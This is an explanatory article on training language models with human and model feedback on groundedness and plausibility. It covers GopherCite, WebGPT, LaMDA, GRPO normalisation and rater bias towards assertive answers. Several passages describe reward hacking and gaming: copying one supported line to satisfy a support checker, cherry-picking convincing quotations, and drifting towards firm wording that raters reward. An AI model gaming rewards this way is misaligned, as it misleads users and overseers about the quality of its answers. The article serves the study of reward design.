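# Reinforcement Learning on Groundedness and Plausibility Feedback: Rewarding Faithful Answers Without Rewarding Confident Ones

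## What do "grounded", "plausible", "confident" and "true" mean here?

Reinforcement learning on groundedness and plausibility feedback trains language models to answer questions from documents. The model writes answers to a question, and people, or software standing in for them, judge whether the documents support each answer and whether it is a sensible reply. Training then makes the better-scored kinds of answer more likely. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained an early system of this sort, DeepMind's GopherCite, on human ratings of both qualities. Developers hope this training will lead to fewer invented claims. But a hurried judge may reward an answer for looking right, and a model trained on enough such judgements may get better mainly at looking right.

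People who talk about chatbots use "grounded", "plausible", "confident" and "true" almost interchangeably. Reward designers have to distinguish them, because rewarding one of these properties can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### One question, six answers

In an invented case, researchers give a drug to 120 patients and report that blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg (millimetres of mercury). They did not measure strokes. A user gives their report to a language model and asks whether the drug prevents strokes. For the last answer in the table, the model instead receives a newspaper story by a journalist who misread the report and wrote that the trial had found fewer strokes.

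| Short name | Answer | Does the source support it? | Wording | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | "This trial can't tell you. Blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg in 120 patients, and nobody measured strokes." | Yes | Assertive | Yes |
| Hedged report | "I may be missing something, but the report seems to cover only blood pressure, which fell by about 4 mmHg. I don't see strokes in it." | Yes | Hedged | Yes |
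| Flat yes | "Yes. The drug prevents strokes." | No | Assertive | Unknown |
| Hedged yes | "It probably prevents some strokes, perhaps one in five, though I can't be sure." | No | Hedged | Unknown |
| Outside fact | "The trial did not measure strokes, but high blood pressure raises the risk of having one." | Only the first half | Assertive | Yes |
| Newspaper's yes | "Yes. The trial found that the drug reduced strokes." | Yes, the newspaper story does | Assertive | No |

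The plain report is an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the sources do not settle the question. It is worded as firmly as the flat yes. A model can be quite certain that a document leaves something open, so a reward that discourages all firm wording would discourage this answer too.

Hedging can change the claim as well as the tone. "The drug might prevent strokes" commits the speaker to so little that the report gives no reason to object. An answer that says "probably" and gives a figure of one in five still makes a claim about the drug, and the report supports neither the claim nor the figure.

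### Supported, faithful and true

A claim is supported when the given source is enough to establish it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) turns this into a test in which a rater judges whether an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where P is the source passage and s is the sentence being checked. If a report says only that a drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg, "According to the report, blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg" passes, but "According to the report, the drug prevents strokes" fails. The rater first has to read the sentence in its context, since "it fell by 4" can't be checked without knowing what fell and when.

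The test allows some inference. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, and the sentence says he was 25 at the time. The passage supports the sentence even though it never states his age. The limits are less clear when the inference depends on background knowledge. In another example, the rater must know which three films make up "The Lord of the Rings", and Rashkin and colleagues concede that such knowledge varies from person to person. A cardiologist, who knows a lot about the subject of the drug report, might feel that lower blood pressure more or less implies fewer strokes. Under the definition, the report doesn't support that claim because it is not enough on its own to establish this drug's effect on strokes, but two honest raters could still disagree.

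An answer is faithful, or grounded, when the sources the model received support every claim in it. The outside fact is unfaithful because the sources don't support its second half, even though any doctor would agree with that half.

A claim is true, or factual, when it matches the world, whatever the source contains. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction early in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They split unsupported material into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information from the article, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in it. More than 70% of the model-written summaries contained at least one of the two kinds. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so in 2020 a claim's absence from the source was a reasonable sign that it was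 false.

GopherCite showed the opposite gap two years later. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers both supported and plausible, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. As in the newspaper example, the source supported a false answer. Rashkin and colleagues had deliberately left source quality out of their test, to be measured separately.

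More recent work suggests that the stand-in from 2020 has worn out. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two tests into one notation. Let R be the reference text and c a claim in the answer, and write R ⊨ c when R gives sufficient evidence for c. Then:

- an answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
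- an answer fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim c that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or any specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

Saying that a source doesn't support an answer is a weaker criticism than saying the source contradicts it. The drug report has no information on strokes, so it neither supports nor contradicts the flat yes.

To test how much the choice of instructions matters, a human annotator labelled 900 quiz answers for factual correctness, and seven language models labelled the same answers under different instructions. With instructions based on faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by one small model, Mistral-7B, that the annotator had cleared. With instructions based on factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 40 but missed 17 bad ones. Its agreement with the annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when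 agreement is perfect, rose from 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers only rose from 0.69 to 0.71, so the same faithfulness instructions led two strong models to label the answers very differently.

Much of what the faithfulness instructions flagged was correct extra detail. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from a set of answers, the false alarm rate dropped from 52.9% to 23.2%. Their references were short quiz answers, and almost any full sentence contains more detail than that, so the gap would probably shrink if the reference were a whole document. The false alarms also count as errors only because the annotator was judging truth. For a system meant to stick to its documents, faithfulness may well be the right target.

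The popular word "hallucination" blurs these distinctions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning spread from text without grounds in the input to text that is wrong about the world. Some benchmarks also consider how an answer is worded. In *HalluScore* (2026), a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty counts as an error and not as a hallucination. If the drug turned out to do nothing for strokes, the flat yes would be a hallucination under that rule, but the hedged yes would only be an error, even though it includes an invented figure.

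### Plausible and confident

"Plausible" has two senses. In the plausibility ratings that Menick and colleagues collected, a plausible answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply of the kind someone might give in conversation. All six answers about the drug would probably be rated plausible. "The trial enrolled 120 patients" would not, even though the report fully supports it.

Apparent plausibility is how right an answer looks to a reader who has not checked it. The flat yes looks right to someone who hasn't opened the report, since most people have heard that high blood pressure is linked to strokes. An answer can pass as a reasonable reply and still look wrong. For example, "Yes, it prevents every stroke" is on topic, but few readers would believe it.

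"Confident" also has two meanings. Assertiveness is how firmly an answer is worded, whatever its accuracy, and there is evidence that raters favour it. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it has to be judged over many answers rather than from a single "90% sure".

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration. To compute it, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, sort predictions into ten bins by stated probability. For each bin, they take the gap between the average stated probability and how often the predicted outcome happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A model that states 90% confidence in a hundred answers and gets sixty right has an error of 0.30. A model can have a low error without being informative. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no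 questions are yes, a model that gives yes a 50% probability every time has an error of zero.

### Faithful to the source, or to the model's reasoning

In work on summaries and document search, "faithful" means faithful to the source. In work on explaining models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. Checking whether an answer is faithful in this second sense means comparing the explanation with what happens inside the network.

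Suppose the model writes the plain report and cites the document, but it had already seen the trial during its original training and would have written the same words without the document. The answer is faithful to the source, but the citation, taken as an account of where the answer came from, is unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not try to guarantee that the quoted evidence was the model's reason for the claim.

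The two senses also differ in whether people can judge them. A person can check an answer against the report but can't check an explanation against the network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Human opinion of an explanation therefore measures only its plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its output.

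In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the same two terms to language models' explanations of their own behavior. They argue that training on human feedback is one reason those explanations read so well, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure this effect.

### How the training works

The usual setting is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents relevant to a question, puts them into the prompt, and has a language model write an answer from them. GopherCite forwarded the user's question to Google Search and did not screen out unreliable pages. The "source" in all the definitions above is whatever the search returned.

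*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Then they optimise the language model, called the policy in this role, by sampling its answers and scoring them with the reward model.

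The preferences usually come as pairs: one question, two answers, and a rater's choice. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. In the usual form,

probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. If a rater picks the flat yes over the hedged report, the training data record only that it won, not whether the rater had read the report, found the other answer evasive, or was in a rush.

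Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. If the human raters were replaced with a checker, a model that estimates whether a source supports a claim or sentence, the policy could earn the maximum reward by copying the line about 4 mmHg in reply to every question about the drug.

A standard brake is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model. ("KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) the cost for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, is a coefficient of 0.04 times

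q/p − log(q/p) − 1,

where p is the probability that the policy gives the token and q the probability under the reference model. If the policy has made a token ten times likelier than it was, the expression comes to about 1.40 and the charge to about 0.056. The penalty depends on distance alone. Changing "may" to "will" in an answer alters one token, so a drift towards firmer wording could be fairly cheap.

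*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt. Earlier methods trained a second large model to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average. The policy writes several answers, each gets a reward R, and the advantage of an answer is

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

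with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

In the drug example, a reward model might give every answer 0.6, add 0.2 if the report supports the answer, and add another 0.2 if the wording is firm.

| Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 1.0 | +0.2 | about +1.41 |
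| Hedged report | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat yes | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged yes | 0.6 | −0.2 | about −1.41 |

The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.141. The best answer does come out on top. But the hedged report and the flat yes tie at zero, so this group gives no direct push towards the cautious, faithful answer or away from the firm, unfounded one. (The value 1.41 comes from dividing the summed squares by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives 1.22, and as *OR Else* (2026) notes, a small constant in the denominator keeps the sum from blowing up when all the rewards are nearly equal.)

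Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the differences between rewards are. Had the rewards been 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799, the advantages would have been practically the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) warns about this for rewards that are noisy and close together, as the scores of a preference-trained reward model often are, and reports better quality and more varied text without the division. This is a problem for groundedness because a small reward for sounding confident can become a large advantage. If four answers are equally supported, and three receive a reward of 0.80 while the fourth receives 0.82 because it sounds more confident, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73. That is more than the plain report received above for being the only answer both supported and firm.

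Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. When rewards are simply right or wrong and the policy succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so progress on very hard and very easy prompts gets extra weight. The weight per unit of improvement is about 7.1 at a success rate of 2%, compared with 2 at a success rate of 50%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes the extra weight by omitting the division.

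Dividing the rewards in each group by their spread can damage calibration too. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to state the probability that disrupting a given gene would have a strong effect in cells, and rewarded it according to the probability it had given to the actual outcome. Standard GRPO, which includes this division, left an expected calibration error of 0.29. Without the division the error was 0.04, and accuracy was about the same (67% and 68%). Once the model leans towards high probabilities, its rewards in a group lie close together when the effect occurs and far apart when it does not. The division therefore magnifies the credit for extreme predictions that turn out right and shrinks the penalty for those that turn out wrong, which pushes later predictions further towards the extremes.

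## How are models trained on human ratings of support and plausibility?

The methods just described assume a reward already exists. To train GopherCite, Menick and colleagues had to build one from human judgements, and their 2022 paper describes the steps in enough detail to show where that reward could diverge from faithfulness.

The system grew out of research on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI models argue a question in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, explained the link in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. Every line of argument in a debate has to end in something the judge can check, and there are few facts that everybody already knows. Quotations from documents would give the judge more to check. Irving had earlier worked on summarization, where raters needed more than the article because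 good summaries explained jargon and converted currencies using facts that the article lacked. A model that looked up and quoted sources would give raters something to check on any question a user asked.

### An answer with a quotation attached

GopherCite is based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The system put text from pages found through Google Search into the model's prompt. The model then wrote a claim, a page title and a quotation from that page, with reserved marks around each part so that software could separate them. In one example about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quotation is a sentence listing the cartoon's characters.

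Because the claim comes first, the probability of the whole output splits in two:

P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents).

The documents are in the prompt throughout, so they can influence the answer, but the model writes its claim before it selects the evidence.

Software ensured that GopherCite's quotations came from the documents. A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary and sampling from the more likely ones. GopherCite could use any token while writing its claim, but once it opened a quotation, the software blocked every token that would not continue a passage in the documents. The model could close the quotation or start a new fragment from elsewhere, so it could splice passages together but not invent words. After supervised training, the model copied its quotations perfectly about 75%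 of the time even without this constraint.

A real quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim beside it. Menick and colleagues left that judgement to people.

### What the raters judged

Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation and page title. They first decided whether each answer was plausible, meaning "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". Off-topic or incoherent answers failed.

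Raters then decided whether the evidence supported the answer. The instructions required evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters were to mark an answer unsupported if they already knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced. They could not look anything up and were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

Finally, raters chose the answer they preferred. They had to choose an answer that passed both tests over one that didn't. In all other cases they could choose freely, though the instructions suggested favoring answers that were helpful, took less reading or used more fluent English. Both the plain report and the hedged report from the drug example would pass both tests. The suggestions would favor the plain one, if only because it is shorter, and a rater who likes firm wording would have another reason to choose it.

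Menick and colleagues recruited only raters who lived in the UK, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round of recruitment, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and the researchers kept the 24 who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. The pool eventually grew to 113 people, and all the human ratings used for training came from this pool. This kind of screening removes careless raters, but if the researchers had overlooked some kind of bad answer, the raters they selected were likely to overlook it too.

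### From ratings to a reward

No good collection of answers in this format existed, so Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher with a few worked examples and generated tens of thousands of candidates. Contractors rated these, and the team fine-tuned Gopher on the answers marked both plausible and supported. This supervised stage lasted 60 steps and covered 5,151 question-and-answer pairs. They kept it short so that the model would learn the format without losing its variety or general abilities.

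The reward model started from a smaller relative of Gopher with 7 billion parameters. From 33,242 pairs of answers it learned to predict which one a rater would prefer, with a tie counting as a 50% chance for each. It also learned to predict whether an individual answer was both supported and plausible. Training minimized the average of the two errors:

loss = ½ × (preference loss + supported-and-plausible loss).

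The second term was an auxiliary loss that trained the network to recognize support and plausibility while it learned to predict preferences. The reward itself was the preference score, so an answer that had passed both tests could still gain reward from anything that made raters prefer it, including its fluency.

Menick and colleagues built 5,817 of those pairs, about one in six, from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims that annotators had compared with Wikipedia, and labeled them automatically instead of having people rate them. Some pairs compare a yes answer with a no answer, both accompanied by the same quotation. Others compare a claim and its evidence with the same claim and random sentences. Because the claim is identical in these, the reward model can't choose by the claim's style and has to use the evidence. When the researchers rated 50 of the constructed pairs themselves,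 they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

Reinforcement learning came last. It used A2C (advantage actor-critic), one of the older methods that compare each reward with a trained network's prediction instead of a group average. The full loss was

0.1 × KL penalty + 0.9 × A2C loss,

with the penalty measured from the supervised model, to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. Malformed answers and misquotations lost points as well. Training ran for 520 steps.

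Each new model supplied answers for the next batch of ratings. The researchers ran the cycle four times on short factual questions and twice on questions that need an explanation.

### How much it helped

The tests used factual queries that people typed into Google (Natural Questions) and requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). The table gives the share of answers that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible. "Best of 64" means that the model wrote 64 answers and raters saw the one with the highest reward score.

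| Answers shown to raters | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |
| Dataset's own answer and evidence | 83.5% | none available |

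The 90% intervals extend six to eight points on either side of the estimates. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised the number of good first answers from 58 to 70. Picking the best of 64 answers from the supervised model, without further training, raised it to 92. Both methods used the same reward model, but the second required generating 64 times as much text for each question.

Combining reinforcement learning with selection did better than selection alone on ELI5. On Natural Questions it did slightly worse, though the difference is within the noise. Menick and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers more alike, which left less to choose from. They also noted that four-fifths of the questions used for reinforcement learning came from ELI5.

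These numbers probably overstate the model's performance a little. The ELI5 questions all had a top Reddit answer that contained a link, so they were more likely than most to have an answer that a document could support. Menick and colleagues also chose 16 and 64 candidates because those numbers had worked best in their own comparisons. Raters preferred the model's answers to the Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, counting ties as half.

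On ELI5, raters found the reinforcement-learned model's chosen answers less and less plausible as the number of candidates grew. The reward model was picking answers that it scored higher but that people thought were worse replies. Menick and colleagues don't explain the decline, but one of their examples shows how an answer can be well supported and still be a poor reply. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside, and the quotation said exactly that. Raters marked the answer supported but implausible. A reward model that has learned to favor a close match between claim and quotation may well pick answers like this when it has enough candidates to choose from.

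### Declining by threshold

GopherCite compared the reward score of its best answer with a fixed threshold and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the score was too low. The policy itself hadn't learned to abstain. With the threshold set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its attempted answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were supported and plausible.

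On ELI5, the system gave 81 good answers and 40 bad ones when it answered all 121 questions. By a rough estimate, answering only 70% of them (about 85) would give about 68 good answers and 17 bad ones. Declining the other 36 would therefore avoid about 23 bad answers but lose about 13 good ones. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability either version of the language model assigned to its own answer.

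A developer can easily adjust a threshold, for example by setting it higher for medical questions than for trivia. However, the threshold applies to a score that estimates how likely a rater is to approve of the answer, and that score could be high for a popular misconception backed by a neat quotation. "I don't know" also gives the user less information than the plain report in the drug example, which described what the trial had measured and what it had left out. The policy itself always tried to answer, whereas later methods train the model to decide whether to answer. In *GRACE* (2026), part of the reward depends on whether the model correctly chose to answer from the evidence.

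### Convincing evidence, picked by the model

Menick and colleagues' definition of support is looser in one way and stricter in another than the "According to P, s" test that Rashkin and colleagues had proposed shortly before. Under that test, raters judge what the source establishes. GopherCite's raters had to judge whether they were convinced, which depends partly on what they already believed. A rater who already thinks that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes needs little persuading by the drug report. But a rater who knows that the journalist misread the trial would have to reject the "yes" answer based on the newspaper, even though the newspaper supports it.

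Asking the question this way makes sense because the quotations were meant to help users decide whether to believe an answer. The raters were often strict. When asked about a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the team. Raters marked this unsupported, presumably because the quotation didn't mention the river or the county. They were more lenient when the question was whether microwaves destroy nutrients. GopherCite answered "No" and added that microwaving might help food retain them. According to the source, microwaves "usually" don't destroy nutrients and might help "in some cases". Raters accepted the answer even though it omitted both qualifications.

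In that case the raters could see the missing words. Often they couldn't, because they and the reward model received only the quotation that the policy had chosen. Suppose the drug report said that blood pressure fell by 4 mmHg overall, but two paragraphs later said that it didn't fall at all in patients over 70. An answer telling an elderly user that the drug lowers blood pressure, with only the first sentence quoted as evidence, would get full marks, because the reward model can't penalize the omission of a sentence it didn't receive.

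Menick and colleagues did this on purpose, to give the reward model the same view as a human user. They also named cherry-picking as a limitation, such as citing a study that other researchers had failed to replicate. To address this, they suggested using a second model to search for evidence against the claim.

Choosing among many candidates makes the problem worse. GopherCite based each of its 64 answers on a single search result, taking the results in turn. The reward model scored each answer without seeing the other pages. If nine pages gave only weak support for a treatment and the tenth had one sentence clearly in its favor, the answer based on the tenth could easily score highest.

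### Supported and false

On TruthfulQA, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were rated supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were rated truthful and informative. These answers came from the supervised model, with the best of 16 selected for each question. The gap therefore reflects the rating scheme and the reward model, not reinforcement learning of the policy. Raters saw the quotations when they judged support and plausibility. For truthfulness and informativeness, they saw only the claims, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers from the dataset.

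Gopher without any of this training scored 21.2% on the truthful-and-informative measure, so learning to cite sources hardly changed the score. The share of truthful answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% to 22.4%. Part of that fall may have come from GopherCite attempting more questions. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the share of informative answers, meaning those that attempted the question, rose from 82.2% to 96.9%.

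Menick and colleagues offered two explanations for answers like the Red Bull one about wings, or another that cited a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451* to claim that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books. The simpler explanation is that the training data contained no advertising slogans, satire or fiction of this kind, so the quality checks never caught the mistake. The other is that raters passed such claims even though, as their comments suggested, they knew the claims weren't literally true.

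The other explanation is that GopherCite has to quote a source, so it does worst when the truth is too obvious for anyone to publish. To answer truthfully about Red Bull, it needs a page saying that the drink doesn't make people grow wings, and nobody writes one. It did get the percentage of the brain that people use right, because there are articles debunking the 10% myth. Menick and colleagues suggested letting models argue from common sense as well as from quotations. In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) also proposed letting it ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true within an advertisement.

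According to the same announcement, participants found the answers to factual questions correct, with satisfactory evidence, about 80% of the time. This is the best-of-64 figure from the table, and the raters had only the quotation as evidence.

### WebGPT and LaMDA

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), published a few months before GopherCite, collected more detailed judgements but used only the overall verdicts for training. It trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, save extracts and write a longer answer from them. Raters comparing two answers were asked to judge how trustworthy each source was and mark every claim for support and relevance before giving an overall verdict, although for most of the project the earlier steps were optional nine times out of ten. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Nakano and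 colleagues tried having the reward model predict some of the other judgements, much as GopherCite's did, but found no significant improvement in its accuracy. That leaves some doubt about how much GopherCite gained from its auxiliary loss.

Selecting the best of 64 answers also worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT. Raters compared both methods' answers with those of a model trained only on human demonstrations. They preferred the selected answers 68% of the time and the reinforcement-learned model's answers 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning might exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner.

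WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credited the search engine's filtering and their instruction to prefer reliable sources, which GopherCite's raters weren't given. The two teams ran their tests differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The instruction also didn't remove the incentive to cherry-pick. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure encouraged models to choose references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represented the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

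Google trained its chatbot LaMDA to check facts without using reinforcement learning. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) had crowdworkers read the model's replies, look up claims that needed checking and rewrite the replies to fit what they found. The researchers then trained the model to imitate both the searches and the rewrites. In one conversation, the model drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was famous decades before her first solo exhibition. After two searches turned up no evidence for this, the model replaced it with a sourced remark about her Japanese flower arranging.

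People rated groundedness to measure the result. Of the replies that made claims about the world on 784 test turns, raters could verify 73.2% against a known source. Groundedness here differs from faithfulness as defined above because the source didn't have to be one the model had received, so a reply from memory would count if a rater could confirm it.

### Language models in the raters' place

All three systems relied on people reading answers, which is slow. Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have since converged on rubrics for tasks where a program can't check the answer. A rubric is a list of criteria. A language model scores the answer on each one, and the combined score is the reward. GopherCite's reward was a predicted preference, but the paper describes it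 as a support model's yes-or-no verdict on each quotation, which is closer to how the newer systems work.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to write research reports, applies the question about support to each claim separately. Software splits the report into claims and collects the passages cited for each. A judge gives a claim 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. A claim with no citation also gets 0 if the judge decides it needed one. If the answer in the drug example cited the trial report for the first half of the outside fact and nothing for the second, the halves would probably get 1 and 0. A person rating the whole answer might have accepted the familiar second half without a citation.

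The wording of the judge's instructions now matters as much as the wording of the raters' did. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) defines "fully supported" to mean that most of the information comes from the passage and that the two are "almost identical". This definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is convincing, but a judge following it could mark down inferences that Rashkin and colleagues allowed, such as working out George Harrison's age from his date of birth. It could also accept a small unsupported detail, because only "most" of the information has to come from the passage. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average score for the content of the citations plus 0.4 times a score for their format, so an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing still gets 0.4.

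GopherCite could attach only one quotation to an answer, but Menick and colleagues pointed out that some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument connecting them. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses this by starting from artificial questions that break down into a known series of facts. The reward depends on whether the model identifies the people or things those facts refer to, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer.

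Human judgement is still needed to measure how good the judges are. Leung and colleagues tested eight language models on 624 claims with citations, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. The models' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1. F1 combines the share of good citations a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. Judges with similar scores still differed in how often they accepted bad citations, and a policy trained on ratings from the more lenient judges would be rewarded for those citations.

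## Do raters and reward models favour confident answers?

Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns a consistent bias as if it were part of what people want. Researchers have looked for a bias towards confident answers in crowdworkers' ratings, public preference data and reward models, and have found one, although much of it is a bias against expressed doubt rather than in favour of expressed certainty.

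### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first examined how different errors affect a single quality score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request had the largest estimated negative effect on ratings. Factual errors lowered ratings much less, as did misrepresenting material in the prompt, which for a news summary means being unfaithful to the article.

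This is awkward for an answer like the plain report in the drug example, which a hurried rater could take for a refusal.

Hosking and colleagues studied tone by adding instructions to the prompts of five models and hiding those instructions from the raters. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more were to use simple or complex language. The instructions could change how many errors the texts contained, so the researchers also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

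| Added instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the prompt, crowdworkers | Misrepresents the prompt, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

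For texts written with no added instruction, the crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. That fraction was more than half for cautious texts and less than a tenth for assertive ones. Making the language simpler or more complex hardly changed how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

The crowdworkers' instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check the texts. But they earned 60 pence per pair of texts, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. That is too little time to verify two product descriptions properly, so judging by tone is a tempting shortcut.

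One weakness of the experiment is that the "experts" had designed it, so they weren't neutral. Another is that the cautious instruction changed more than the wording. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and even after Hosking and colleagues removed the refusals, the cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. That could explain why they contained fewer errors. But it doesn't easily explain why the crowdworkers found more errors in the cautious texts than in the baseline texts when the researchers found fewer, unless the assertive texts' errors were harder to spot.

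A third group rated how assertive each text was, and those ratings correlated strongly with quality (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the group was rating how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and good texts tend to persuade. The average quality ratings are more informative about tone. Texts written under the assertive instruction scored only slightly above the baseline, and the cautious ones scored lowest.

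### Doubt loses more than certainty wins

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar asymmetry in data used to train reward models. They distinguished strengtheners ("I'm certain it's"), weakeners ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") and plain statements with neither, and counted them in four public preference datasets, including the WebGPT comparisons. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in chosen answers (2.72% against 2.95%), the opposite of what we would expect if raters liked displays of certainty. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

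These counts don't prove that raters rejected answers because of their hedges. In another part of the study, Zhou and colleagues had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express how sure they were. Answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, and answers with strengtheners 53%. If hedged answers in the preference data also tended to be worse, raters who cared only about quality would have rejected them more often too.

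Whether raters like certainty or dislike doubt matters when a developer chooses a remedy. If a developer assumes that raters like certainty, they might deduct reward for phrases such as "definitely" and "I'm 100% sure". In the drug example, the flat yes ("Yes. The drug prevents strokes.") contains no such phrase, so it would keep its full reward and the hedged report would still score lower.

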